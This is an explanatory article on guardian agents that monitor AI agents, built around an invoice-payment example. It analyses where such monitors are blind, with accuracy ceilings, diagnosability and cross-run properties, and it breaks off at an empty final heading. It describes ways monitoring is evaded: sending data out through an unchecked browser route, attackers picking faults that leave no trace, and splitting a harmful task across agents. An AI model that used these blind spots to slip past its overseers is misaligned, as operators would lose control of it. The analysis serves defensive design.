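# How a guardian agent's position limits the errors it can catch

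## What guardian agents do and what they can see

A guardian agent is an AI system that supervises other AI agents. Those agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks by calling tools to search databases, send messages, edit files and move money. The guardian reads some of what they produce, then lets the work through, stops it or raises an alarm. Companies are interested in guardians because they expect agents to produce more work than people can check.

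How many errors a guardian catches depends on how well it reasons and on its position, meaning the points in the work from which it receives copies. If an agent fetches the wrong document and writes a report consistent with it, a guardian that reads only the report has no evidence of the mistake, however capable its model is.

### The term and its market

Vendors and consultants tend to borrow their definition from Gartner, a research and advisory firm. In Gartner's *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (2025), a press release, the term covers anything from an assistant that helps a person review content to an autonomous agent that makes its own plans and redirects or blocks what other agents do. The checks may use AI, or they may be deterministic, meaning that a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. Gartner sorts guardian agents into three types by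 use:

- Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use.
- Monitors track what agents do, so that a person or another AI system can follow up.
- Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the agents are running.

Gartner's undated explainer *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* describes much the same jobs as phases in the technology's development. Gartner expects quality control to come first, then observation, then protection, when guardians would shut down a "rogue" AI before it does harm.

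The types differ in what a guardian may do with its verdict, though not necessarily in what it reads. A protector needs an enforcement point, which is a component that actions must pass through and that can block them. But a protector that reads a one-page summary has no better grounds for its decision than a reviewer that reads the same summary.

Gartner followed with a market guide on 25 February 2026, which the identity-security vendor Orchid Security summarised in an article for The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site. In the guide's short definition, guardian agents supervise AI agents, "helping ensure agent actions align with goals and boundaries". Gartner wants these products to make agents' actions visible and traceable, evaluate the agents continuously, and inspect and enforce at runtime. It describes current deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots", though some advanced organisations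 already use early versions.

These claims about the market come from firms with a stake in it. Gartner sells advice to the buyers, and Orchid sells them software. Gartner forecasts that guardian agents will make up at least 10 to 15% of agentic AI markets by 2030, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors they will catch. Estimates of how many organizations use agents also vary widely. In a Gartner webinar poll of 147 CIOs and IT leaders in May 2025, 28% had deployed any agents, whereas Orchid cites a 2025 survey by the venture group Team8 in which nearly 70% of enterprises ran agents in production. The two surveys had different respondents and perhaps different definitions of an agent. In the Gartner webinar, 52% of 125 respondents said their agents work, or will work, mainly on internal administration such as IT, HR and accounting, so an agent that handles invoices is an ordinary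 case.

### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

Microsoft announced a product called Guardian Agents on 19 October 2026. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes how the system works. Discovery tools look for agents on employees' machines and can recognise 60 types, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent gets a risk score based on signals from Microsoft's security tools for identities, devices, cloud services and networks. The score rises if the agent strays from the intentions of its user or organisation. As it rises, the system restricts the agent further. It might first remove the agent's ability to change anything but leave its read access, it can hold higher-impact actions for human approval, and at the highest scores it isolates or stops the agent. A change in the score also prompts the Guardian Agents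 to investigate. They recommend containment or apply it themselves, while people keep control of policy and approval rules.

Radar Digital's *Microsoft announces Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that approves expenses. If the agent starts doing things outside its task, the controls can block its changes or stop it. This seems a sensible way to catch an agent that behaves strangely, but an agent that approves the wrong amount while using its usual permissions and network connection would probably change few of the signals the controls monitor.

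The monitoring runs outside the sandbox that holds the agent, so a compromised agent cannot switch it off. This placement protects the monitoring but does not let the guardian see more. According to Radar Digital, Microsoft's security chief, Hayete Gallot, accepts that observing what an agent does falls short of understanding why it did it, and wants future controls to cover the reasons too.

The October features began in private preview. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced general availability of the wider platform, now called Microsoft Perception. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists the released parts, which include four "blue team" agents that work on defence against attacks and a Recon Agent.

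### An invoice pipeline and its observation points

A company might pay its suppliers through a pipeline, a series of stages that each use the output of earlier ones. The pipeline takes in an invoice, retrieves the purchase order (the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price), calculates the amount due, writes an approval summary and pays. For an invoice of 40 pumps at $120 each, $4,800 in total, the summary would contain the supplier's name, the quantity and unit price, a statement that the amount matches the purchase order, and a recommendation to pay $4,800.

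The guardian reads only the invoice and the summary. This arrangement is reasonable because both documents are short, a model needs little compute to read them, and a human approver might well have asked for the same two. The full record of the run, called the trace, is much longer and also includes the search, the purchase order, the calculation, the payment request and the payment tool's reply.

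An observation point is a place in the pipeline where the guardian receives a copy of whatever passes through. The guardian misses some information at each of the six obvious observation points.

| Observation point | What the guardian would read here | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User input | The invoice and any instruction that came with it | Everything the agents do next, and whether the invoice is genuine |
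| Retrieved documents | The purchase order that the search returned | The orders that the search did not return, one of which may be the right one |
| Messages between agents | The amount that one agent passes to the next | Work that an agent did not write down, and anything that travels through shared files or memory |
| Tool calls | The request to pay $4,800 to a certain account | What the payment tool then did, and whether anyone had authorised this payment |
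| Tool results | A reply that the payment succeeded | Whatever the tool does not report |
| Final output | The approval summary | The sources and steps behind it, and everything that happens after approval |

The gap at tool calls is easy to overlook because a tool call looks like the action itself. A payment request can have a valid credential and the correct form even if nobody wanted the payment. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which specific actions the agent has authority to take. The guardian needs to see the mandate behind a request, as well as the request itself, to judge whether the agent has that authority.

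Tool results have a different weakness because they come from the same tool whose work the guardian is checking. If a payment service sends a transfer twice but reports one success, the guardian can't see the duplicate in the result.

How a company installs its guardian largely determines what it can see and do. The consultancy Deloitte distinguishes guardians that developers build into an agent application from stand-alone ones that a company adds afterwards. Gartner's market guide divides them further into six delivery models, and Orchid's commentary in The Hacker News describes what some of these miss. A gateway, which routes agents' traffic through a central control point, covers only the traffic that teams send through it. A module inside an agent platform can act quickly but covers only that platform. An extension to the orchestration layer, the software that hands out work among agents,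 helps only where the company runs its agents through a common layer. Stand-alone platforms gather logs from many places into one view, but many of them focus more on observing than on intervening. Orchid has an interest in concluding that companies need an independent layer across all their systems, but its description of the gaps is plausible even without that conclusion.

The vendor Markup AI describes guardians as overseeing agents' interactions with tools, data, APIs and humans. Taken literally, that requires several observation points at once. Even a guardian with all six observation points would not see how much money left the bank, whether the pumps arrived, or what other runs of the same pipeline did last week, unless someone also gave it those records.

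### Five faults

The pipeline can go wrong in many ways. Five of them are enough to separate the cases that matter.

1. **The wrong purchase order.** The company renegotiated the price to $105 a pump, so it owes $4,200. The search returns last year's order, at $120, and the summary correctly notes that the invoice matches the order retrieved. The guardian reads an invoice for $4,800 and a summary for $4,800.

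2. **The double payment.** The guardian approves a correct summary. The payment tool sends the money, loses the bank's confirmation, tries again and sends it a second time. The supplier receives $9,600. Both documents that the guardian read were accurate.

3. **The saved supplier detail.** In an earlier run an agent misread one digit of the supplier's bank account number and saved the result to memory. Memory is a form of persistent state, the files, records and stored notes that outlast a run and feed later ones. Every later run takes the account number from there. The summary gives the supplier's name and not the account, so the guardian finds nothing amiss in the first run or in the ones that follow.

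4. **The contract limit.** The contract allows $20,000 a year, and company policy allows any single payment under $5,000. Five invoices of $4,800 arrive over several months. Each passes, and together they come to $24,000. The guardian, which handles one invoice at a time, could approve all five without misreading a word.

5. **The arithmetic error.** The summary lists 40 pumps at $120 and gives the total as $4,880. The invoice, which the guardian has also read, says $4,800. The guardian approves the payment anyway.

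### Structural blind spots and judgement errors

In all five faults the guardian approved and the company lost money, so they look alike from the outside. The arithmetic error, though, was a judgement error, because the guardian had the quantity, the unit price and the correct total, which was all it needed, and still drew the wrong conclusion. A better model in the same position might have caught the error, and a few lines of code that multiply 40 by 120 would have.

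The other four are structural blind spots, errors that the guardian cannot catch because what it sees is the same, or nearly the same, with and without the error. One can test for this by imagining a second run without the error. If the company had never renegotiated, $120 would have been the agreed price, and the invoice and summary would have been identical. Whatever its method or intelligence, a guardian that rejects the bad payment because of what it has read must also reject the good one. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) uses the same idea to derive an exact upper limit on the accuracy any monitor can reach from a given input.

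Blindness is a matter of degree, which is why the definition includes "nearly the same". Xu's main example is a service with many customers that leaks one customer's data to another. A reply containing someone else's street address looks like any other reply with a street address, but one that gives the delivery address as "O+", a blood type, is visibly wrong to anyone who knows what an address looks like. Real leaks fall anywhere between those two, and so do invoice errors. A summary drawn from the wrong purchase order might mention an odd part number, which would give an alert guardian slight evidence of the error.

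Judgement errors are also fairly common. Xu tested nine language models on leaks like the blood-type one and measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty cases flagged and the share of sound cases passed. Guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all some way behind the current frontier, and newer ones may do better. Still, a guardian can miss an error even when it has the information needed to catch it.

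A guardian can sometimes see an error without being able to recognise it. Suppose a forged invoice carries a new bank account number. The guardian sees the number, but would need the company's supplier register to know that it is wrong. Xu treats such cases separately, dividing a monitor's shortfall into three parts: information its input cannot show, information it lacks the knowledge to recognise, and information it could have used but didn't. For a guardian in a company, the forged account number belongs in practice with the blind spots because the remedy is the same. The guardian needs more information, in this case a copy of the register, and making it more capable would not help.

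The remedy also differs between blind spots, and letting the guardian see one more stage is often not enough. A guardian that could read the retrieved purchase order would see $120 on it and detect no error. To catch the mistake, it would need to know that a newer order exists. It could catch the double payment by checking the bank's records, the misread account number by comparing it with the supplier's own details, and the breach of contract by keeping a running total across invoices. The guardian needs no further information to catch the arithmetic error.

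A guardian's verdicts don't show which of the five faults occurred, because the log entry is "approved" in every case. To find out why the guardian missed something, an investigator needs an exact copy of what the guardian received at the time.

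## What theory says a monitor can infer from its position

Theorists use an observation function to describe which parts of a run reach a guardian. The function takes in everything that happened and returns the part the guardian sees, called the view. For the invoice pipeline, the view contains only the invoice and the approval summary.

### When two runs look the same

As the wrong purchase order showed, even a very capable guardian must treat a sound run and a faulty run alike if they produce the same view. Deciding partly at random doesn't help, because the guardian would be equally likely to raise an alarm on either run. A vote among ten models doesn't help either if all ten read the same summary.

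Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves this for monitors of AI agents, together with the converse. A perfect monitor for a given question exists exactly when any two runs with the same view also have the same correct answer. If they do, one could in principle write a table that lists the correct answer for each view, and the table would be the monitor. (It might be far too large to write down. The result concerns the information in the view and gives no recipe for building a monitor.)

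Because the condition depends on the question, a limited view can be enough. In Ferrando's example, an agent needs approval before it repairs a computer system. The monitor doesn't have to see the credential behind the approval if a trusted validator checks it and reports whether it is valid. But the validator also has to identify the incident the approval is for, or the monitor can't tell approval for this repair from approval for another.

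Filtering can also change what the remaining events mean. Suppose a rule requires approval within the last six events, and an engineer removes routine diagnostic messages from the monitor's feed. An approval that was too old to count can then appear among the last six events the monitor sees.

A monitor that sees many interactions can still lack the information it needs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling*, study teams of agents that divide up the work as they go. They find that knowing which agent passed something to which isn't enough to determine whether valid evidence supports the work or whether a suitable agent is doing it. In the invoice pipeline, one agent passes a price to the next whether or not anyone checked that the purchase order was current. Zhang and colleagues therefore record what work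 remains, who is responsible for it and what evidence justified each change, and link these records to the interaction log.

### An upper limit on accuracy

In practice, faulty runs often look slightly different from sound ones, or look different some of the time. The total variation distance (TV) measures the size of this difference. Sound and faulty runs may produce views in a given set, such as all summaries that contain an odd part number, at different rates. TV is the largest difference between the two rates over all possible sets of views. It is 0 if sound and faulty runs produce every view equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same view.

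The upper limit that Xu derives for any monitor that reads a single trace is

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

The proof is short. Let P₀ be the distribution of views from sound runs and P₁ the distribution from faulty runs, and let A be the set of views that the guardian approves. The guardian passes a share P₀(A) of the sound runs and flags a share 1 − P₁(A) of the faulty ones. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

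1/2 × [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = 1/2 + 1/2 × [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The last bracket is the difference between the two distributions on one set, A, and TV is the largest such difference on any set, so the bracket can't exceed TV. A guardian that decides at random is a mixture of guardians that don't, so its difference is an average of theirs and can't exceed TV either. A guardian reaches this limit if it approves exactly the views that are more likely in a sound run than in a faulty one.

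Xu acknowledges that the inequality is a classical result about choosing between two equally likely explanations. The new part is measuring monitors against the limit it sets. Xu calls a monitor's distance below that limit its oversight gap. A monitor that scores 50% when TV is 0 has no gap, because no monitor could score higher.

Suppose the wrong purchase order leaves a sign in the summary, such as an odd part number, in 30% of faulty runs, and that this sign never appears in a sound run. In the other 70% of faulty runs, the summaries look just like those from sound runs. The sign is therefore absent from all sound runs and 70% of faulty ones, so TV is 0.3 and the ceiling is 65%. The best guardian flags every summary with the sign and passes the rest. It catches 30% of the faults and passes 100% of the sound runs, which averages to 65%.

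The guardian could catch more faults by also flagging some summaries at random, but it would raise more false alarms. If it flagged half of the summaries without the sign, it would catch 65% of the faults and stop 50% of the sound payments, and its balanced accuracy would fall to 57.5%. To catch 90% of the faults, it would have to stop about 86% of the sound payments. A less reliable sign would also lower the ceiling. If odd part numbers also appeared in 10% of sound runs, TV would be 0.2 and the ceiling would be 60%.

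Adding an observation point can't lower the limit on what a guardian can detect, because the guardian could always ignore the extra material. A real model may do worse with more to read, but that doesn't change the limit. Summarising the material can't raise the limit, because two runs that look the same before the summary also look the same after it.

### Three ways to fall short

The limit assumes a guardian that knows exactly how often each view comes from a sound run and how often from a faulty one. No real guardian knows this. Xu therefore adds a second, lower limit for a class of monitors with restricted knowledge. It has the same form, but TV gives way to TV_H, the largest difference that any monitor in the class can make use of. The two limits give a size to each of the three parts of a monitor's shortfall from 100%:

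- Irreducible: 1/2 − TV/2, which no monitor with this view can recover.
- Knowledge: (TV − TV_H)/2, which a monitor could recover only if it knew more about what the views mean.
- Utilisation: 1/2 + TV_H/2 − balanced accuracy, which the monitor had the information and knowledge to recover but didn't.

Suppose the sign in the 30% case comes in two forms. In 20% of faulty runs the summary contradicts itself, which any careful reader could notice. In another 10% it contains a normal-looking part number that the supplier has discontinued, which a reader would notice only with the supplier's catalogue. TV is still 0.3, but for guardians without the catalogue TV_H is 0.2, and their ceiling is 60%. A guardian that scores 55% falls 45 points short of a perfect score. Of those points, 5 are utilisation, which is the most a better model could gain. Another 5 are knowledge, which the catalogue would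 make available. The remaining 35 are irreducible and would require a different observation point.

The knowledge part can be as large as the whole gap between guessing and perfection. If every sound summary gives a price of $105 and every faulty one gives $120, TV is 1. A program that knew the right price would never err, but a guardian that doesn't know it can only guess. Xu built a test case of this kind as a control. At the opposite extreme, ordinary knowledge is enough to catch the blood type in the address field, and the language models' entire shortfall of 39 points there was utilisation.

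The split is hard to apply because someone has to decide which monitors belong to the restricted class. Nobody can list everything a language model knows, so the line between knowing too little and using too little of what it knows is partly a matter of choice, though that choice doesn't affect the irreducible part.

### Noticing an error and locating it

A monitor can see enough to notice that something is wrong (detection) but too little to find where it went wrong (diagnosis).

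In the pump order, the company owes $4,200 for 40 pumps at $105 each. If the search returns a purchase order with a price of $110, this retrieval error raises the final amount by $200, to $4,400. The final amount is also $4,400 if the price is right but the calculation adds a $200 delivery charge that the price already covers. A guardian that has the correct total can detect that the amount is $200 too high, but it can't tell which stage to repair. If the retrieval error adds $200 and a calculation error subtracts $200, the final amount is correct and the guardian detects no error.

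A second observation point after retrieval separates the cases. There the guardian reads the price on the purchase order and multiplies it by 40.

| Retrieval error | Calculation error | Deviation after retrieval | Deviation in the final amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 0 | 0 |
| +$200 | none | +$200 | +$200 |
| none | +$200 | 0 | +$200 |
| +$200 | −$200 | +$200 | 0 |

A guardian that sees only the last column has one equation (retrieval error + calculation error = deviation) with two unknowns. The second-to-last column provides the second equation.

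To fill in the column after retrieval, though, the guardian needs to know the correct price. Without it, the guardian can only compare the outputs of retrieval and the calculation. Those two numbers differ only by the calculation error, so the second observation point would let the guardian locate a calculation error but not determine whether the purchase order was the right one.

The two errors that cancel can still cause a loss later, even though the supplier received the right sum this time. The wrong price is $5 too high per pump, so if the next order is for 100 pumps and the calculation again takes off $200, the company overpays by $300.

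Control engineers have a general theory of this problem. They call a system observable if someone who records its outputs for long enough can work out its internal state, an idea the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960. For linear systems, the test amounts to counting independent equations, as in the table, and readings taken at different times can supply them. Suppose the guardian still sees only final amounts, but compares an order for 40 pumps with one for 80. A price error of $5 a pump makes the first amount $200 too high and the second $400 too high, while a spurious delivery charge of $200 makes both $200 too high. The guardian can therefore tell the two errors apart using two readings from the same position. Two orders for 40 pumps would not be enough, because the second equation would repeat the first.

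### Diagnosability

Agents mostly act in discrete steps, and a related theory covers systems that do. Engineers describe a discrete-event system by the sequences of events it can produce, and an observer sees only some of those events. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, credits Sampath and colleagues with introducing diagnosability for such systems in 1995. A system is diagnosable if, whenever a hidden fault occurs, the observer can be certain of it within some fixed number of further steps.

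Bollig compares four small systems. Each normally emits the signal p at every step and can suffer an error that the observer doesn't see directly.

- In one system, the output switches from p to r two steps after the error and stays there. The observer who sees r knows that an error has happened.
- In another, the output after an error is still p forever. No observer can ever tell.
- Another emits nothing at the moment of the error and then returns to p. An observer who counts the steps will notice the gap.
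- In the last, r always follows an error eventually, but the wait can be arbitrarily long. Detection is certain but has no deadline.

Most of these have counterparts in the invoice pipeline. If a payment goes to a misread account number, the supplier may complain, and that complaint corresponds to r. An overpayment may never produce a signal if the supplier keeps it without reporting it.

Bollig proves that a perfect diagnoser, one that catches every fault within the deadline and never raises a false alarm, exists exactly when the system is diagnosable. If the system isn't diagnosable, some faulty run produces the same observations as some fault-free run up to the deadline, so no diagnoser can classify both correctly. For a system with finitely many states and a deadline fixed in advance, an efficient algorithm can check whether such a pair of runs exists. An engineer could therefore learn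 before building a guardian that no guardian in that position would be perfect. Nobody has a finite model that captures everything a language-model agent might do, so for agents the check would apply only to a simplified description, and its result would be only as reliable as that description.

In this field, "diagnosable" means only that the observer can detect that a fault occurred. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) uses "isolatable" for a system in which the observer can also identify the type of fault within a bounded number of events. The overpayment of $200 would be diagnosable but not isolatable. The paper also makes the common simplifying assumption that no run contains more than one type of fault, which excludes the case in which a retrieval error and a calculation error cancel each other out.

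A guardian that blocks payments has a harder task than one that reports them, because it must act before the harm occurs. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) defines a system as predictable if an observer can warn of every fault before it happens, and warns only when a fault will follow. A misdirected payment that comes to light only through the supplier's complaint is detectable but not predictable, because the complaint comes after the payment.

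### Properties that compare two runs

In the cases so far, each run was sound or faulty by itself, but the guardian saw too little of it to tell. For some requirements, a guardian could read a run's complete trace and still not know whether the system complies.

The standard account of these requirements is *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009). An ordinary requirement, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", can be judged one trace at a time, because each trace either contains such a write or doesn't. A hyperproperty applies to the whole set of traces that a system can produce. One example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users see. Judging one trace requires a second trace that shows what the other users would have seen if the secret actions had never happened. Another example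 is a limit on the average response time over all runs, since whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others.

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if any violation can be demonstrated with at most k traces. In their example, a system splits a secret into k shares and must never reveal all of them across its runs. Each run might reveal only one share, which is harmless on its own. Many forms of noninterference are 2-safety, because two runs are enough to expose a leak.

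*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents with the example of a scheduling assistant. The user lets the assistant share when they are free or busy, but not why. Two weeks might have the same free slots, Tuesday morning and Thursday afternoon. In one week, a busy block on Wednesday is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers Tuesday. In the other, the block is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers Thursday. Both offers are for slots that are free, but if the interview changed the offer, the assistant has used information the user didn't authorise it to use. The paper's rule is that if two runs have the same declared purpose, and everything that purpose authorises the assistant to use is the same, they must disclose the same things.

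From this they prove that a monitor that reads one trace at a time and never raises a false alarm will never detect a violation of the rule. Any trace could come from a system that only ever produces that one. Such a system complies with the rule because the trace agrees with itself, so flagging it would be a false alarm. This is true of every trace, so the monitor can't flag anything.

A monitor could try to get around the theorem in two ways. It could label private data and track where the assistant copies it. This would catch an assistant that wrote "interview" in its message, but it would miss the leak in the calendar example, where the assistant copies nothing private. The monitor could instead block every message the assistant sends after reading a private entry. This would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent nearly everything else the assistant is meant to do.

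Pandey and colleagues sort authorisation failures into eight classes and find that a sufficiently well-informed monitor of single runs can cover seven, though one of them only with some false alarms. Those seven include acting outside the user's task and exceeding the user's consent. The eighth is the calendar type, and none of the six existing guardrail systems they survey compares runs in the way needed to catch it. The theorem therefore sets a permanent limit, but a much narrower one than its wording might suggest.

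The logical result also concerns certainty, which is separate from the accuracy limit. Xu warns against concluding that TV is 0 because no single trace proves a violation. If a leaky assistant offers Thursday in 60% of weeks and a careful one does so in 40%, one offer of Thursday doesn't prove a leak, but TV is 0.2 and a monitor given both frequencies could reach 60% accuracy. The logical result does guarantee that some pairs of careful and leaky systems produce identical views.

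### Getting hold of the second run

A breach of the contract limit in the invoice pipeline is an ordinary fault if the guardian reads the year's ledger as one long trace, because all five payments happened. The limit resembles the kind of requirement just described because no single payment breaches it. In the calendar example, however, the week without the interview never took place, so no archive contains it. Someone has to create it by running the assistant again with the private entry changed.

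Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary requirement on k copies of the system running side by side. In principle, then, a monitor that watches two copies together can detect violations of a 2-safety requirement, which a monitor of single runs can't. The second run has to be real, since the models in Xu's experiments did no better than chance when they had to imagine one.

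Language-model agents often answer the same request in different ways, so a difference between two runs might be a leak or just ordinary variation. The monitor therefore has to compare how often each answer occurs over many runs. Xu shows that the number of replays needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in frequency, so a leak that shifts the assistant's choices half as much takes about four times as many replays to detect.

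The monitor also has to choose which parts of the two runs to compare. We can apply Xu's formula to an example with made-up numbers. Suppose a reply has ten parts, a leak shows up in one of them at random, and each part differs between two innocent replays 20% of the time. The monitor raises an alarm if any part it compares is different. Its balanced accuracy is 54% if it compares one part, and peaks at 58% with four or five. With all ten it falls to 55%, because 89% of innocent pairs differ somewhere. Reducing innocent variation would help more than choosing the parts better, which is a reason to compare a single well-defined item, such as the slot that the assistant offered, and ignore the wording around it.

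### Evidence spread over several traces

A company may run many agents and give each one its own guardian. The company can then have all the evidence of a fault even though no single guardian sees all of it.

Suppose a purchasing agent's trace records the agreed price of a pump and a payment agent's trace records the price paid. Half of all orders are at $105 and half at $120. The two prices match in sound runs and differ in faulty runs, equally often in either direction. Each agent's guardian reads only that agent's trace, so it sees $105 half the time and $120 half the time, whether the runs are sound or faulty. TV is therefore 0 for each guardian, but it is 1 for anyone who reads both traces, since comparing the two prices reveals whether a run is faulty.

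Bollig calls this situation decentralised diagnosis. Several observers watch the same system, each through its own observation function, and the arrangement succeeds if at least one of them can always work out that a fault has occurred. The alarm goes off as soon as any observer is certain of a fault. The arrangement fails with the two price records because neither guardian can ever be certain. Adding guardians with equally narrow views wouldn't change that, but letting one guardian read both records would.

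The division can also be deliberate. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe how an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work to others, could split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and send each one to a different agent. No single agent's trace would reveal the task, but all the traces together would. They suggest watching the orchestrator's own trace, since it contains every request it sent. This is good advice where there is one orchestrator and the company can read its trace. It would not help with the two price records if the orchestrator had only told one agent to order and the other to pay, because neither price would appear in its messages.

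According to Pramod and colleagues, a monitor can see at most what its deployer controls. If a company runs all the agents, its guardian can in principle read all their traces, merged in time order. If some of the agents belong to a supplier or a software vendor, the guardian can see the messages they exchange with the company's agents, but not what happens inside the other organization's system. Standards for communication between agents don't remove this limit. Ferrando's monitoring system supports one such standard, Agent2Agent, and can match a remote agent's messages to the local task. However, the remote agent's internal steps stay hidden, and the matching doesn't establish which event caused which across the two systems.

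For the invoice pipeline, this means that the monitor initially can't see the supplier's own record of its bank account, the one document that would expose the misread digit. The company can ask the supplier to send it, but rearranging observation points within the pipeline won't make it visible.

### Where the numbers would have to come from

Each ceiling holds for a stated distribution of views from sound runs and another of views from faulty runs. The 65% in the worked case followed from assuming that 30% of faults leave a sign. It would be the same whether the search returned the wrong purchase order once in ten runs or once in a million, because balanced accuracy gives sound and faulty runs equal weight. The theory therefore can't predict how many errors a guardian will miss in a year.

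The ceiling also depends on the mixture of faults. Suppose half of a company's faulty runs contain arithmetic errors that are always visible in the summary, and the other half contain wrong purchase orders that never are. TV for this mixture is 0.5, and the ceiling is 75%. At another company, where only one faulty run in ten contains an arithmetic error and the rest contain wrong purchase orders, the same guardian in the same position has a ceiling of 55%. A score from a vendor's test set therefore applies to a buyer only to the extent that the test faults resemble the buyer's.

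Estimating TV for a real pipeline would require a sample of correctly labelled faulty runs. Companies mostly find such runs through signs the faults leave, so faults that leave signs will be overrepresented in the sample and the estimated ceiling will tend to be too high. Deliberately inserting faults avoids this bias, because the experimenter knows which runs are faulty regardless of what the guardian sees, but the experimenter then chooses the mix of faults. An attacker can also choose the mix, and has a strong incentive to pick faults that leave no sign.

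## How missed errors add up: the calculations

An accuracy ceiling describes a single run, but a company runs its pipeline thousands of times and keeps many of the results. Even a small gap in the guardian's view can therefore do more damage over time. The damage depends on how often agents use the gap, how long the resulting errors last, and whether small errors tend to go in the same direction.

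### Repeated exposure

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, considers a monitor that covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can affect the world, such as calls to outside services and writes to databases. If each action has a 1% chance of taking an uncovered route, and the actions are independent, the chance that the monitor misses at least one of n actions is

1 − 0.99^n.

If each action independently has a 1% chance of going unchecked, the chance that at least one goes unchecked is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000. Agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions in a single task, so McCann concludes that 99% coverage is inadequate for them and argues for an architecture in which every action must pass through one control point.

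The arithmetic is correct, but a guardian that covers 99% of routes may not cover 99% of actions, because an agent with 100 tools may use five of them for nearly everything. The calculation also treats each action as an independent random draw, but agents don't choose their tools at random. Suppose the invoice company pays foreign suppliers through a separate bank portal that sends no data to the guardian, and 1% of all payments go through it. If one agent handles all the foreign suppliers, the guardian misses every payment that agent makes and none of the other agents' payments.

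| How the unseen 1% arises | Chance that 100 actions by one agent include an unseen one | Average number unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every action has an independent 1% chance | 63% | 1 |
| One agent in 100 always uses the unseen route and the rest never do | 1% | 1 |
| Every agent uses the unseen route for exactly one action in each 100 | 100% | 1 |

The average is the same in every row, so it is a safer planning figure than the 63%. But the pattern affects how easily the company can find the gap. If one agent in 100 makes all the unseen payments, an audit of a single agent picked at random has a 99% chance of finding nothing. A list of all the payment tools, showing which ones report to the guardian, would reveal the gap immediately.

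Not every unseen action is wrong. If 1% of payments take a route the guardian can't see, and 1% of payments are wrong whichever route they take, one payment in 10,000 is both wrong and unseen. The chance of at least one such payment is about 1% in 100 payments and reaches 63% only after 10,000.

That estimate could easily be too optimistic, because wrong actions may be concentrated on the route the guardian doesn't check. In one of McCann's examples, a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive information but doesn't check its web browser, and the agent sends data out as part of a web address. An attacker who knew about the filter would choose the browser every time. An agent with no bad intent might also use the browser if it tries another tool whenever the guardian blocks the first.

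### Errors that stay in the system

For errors that outlast a run, like the misread account number, what matters is how many are in the company's records at any time. Let U(t) be the number of undetected errors on day t. A simple model is

U(t+1) = (1 − r)U(t) + λ(1 − d),

where λ is the number of new errors per day, d is the share of them that the guardian catches, and r is the share of old errors that someone repairs each day.

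Suppose the agents make 10 errors a day and the guardian catches 90% of them, so one a day gets through. With no repair, the records contain 100 errors after 100 days and the number keeps rising. If the company repairs 5% of the old errors each day, the number levels off at 20, because the company is then repairing one error a day, as many as get through. Starting from clean records, the company would have about 10 errors after two weeks and 18 after 45 days.

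In general, the number of wrong records levels off at λ(1 − d)/r. This is the number of daily misses, λ(1 − d), multiplied by the average lifetime of an error, 1/r days, which is 20 here. Halving the lifetime lowers this level as much as halving the misses. Wrong records continue to do harm even when their number is constant. If agents consult each of the 20 wrong records once a day, they make 20 decisions a day on wrong information.

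Now suppose 30% of the errors arise where the guardian has no observation point, so it cannot catch three of the 10 daily errors. If it catches 90% of the other seven, 3.7 errors a day get through. If it catches 99% of them, 3.07 get through, and no guardian in that position can get below 3. Cutting its judgement errors to a tenth therefore reduces the total by only 17%. Better placement would reduce it more. If new observation points halved the share of errors out of view, a guardian that catches 90% of the errors in view would miss 2.35 a day, 36% fewer than the original 3.7.

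A guardian doesn't see some errors arise because no agent does anything to cause them. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent that they live in Boston and later moves to Austin. The stored fact was true when the agent wrote it, so a guardian that checked it then would have been right to pass it. A supplier's stored account number can also become outdated when the supplier changes banks.

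The repair rate is probably the weakest part of the model. A single r implies that people are equally likely to find every error, but an error that was hard to see when it happened may also be hard to find later. Suppose the company repairs 5% a day of the errors that the guardian could have seen, but only 1% a day of the hidden ones. At 0.7 new errors a day, the first group levels off at 14, while the hidden group, at 3 a day, levels off at 300. Repair may also have a fixed capacity. If a team can fix only three errors a day and 3.7 new ones occur, its backlog grows by 0.7 a day indefinitely.

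Software repositories give a rough idea of how long real errors last. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 300,000 changes that AI coding assistants had made to public code, ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each change, and checked whether the issues introduced by each change were still in the latest version. They found that 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still there. If all of these issues had been introduced six months earlier, that would imply a repair rate of about 0.8% a day, and with one missed error a day the total would level off at around 120 errors instead of 20. But the issues had different ages, and 89% of all those found were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but aren't necessarily faults. The study also covered only issues that a checker can detect, and errors that no checker detects may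 well last longer.

### Errors that produce more errors

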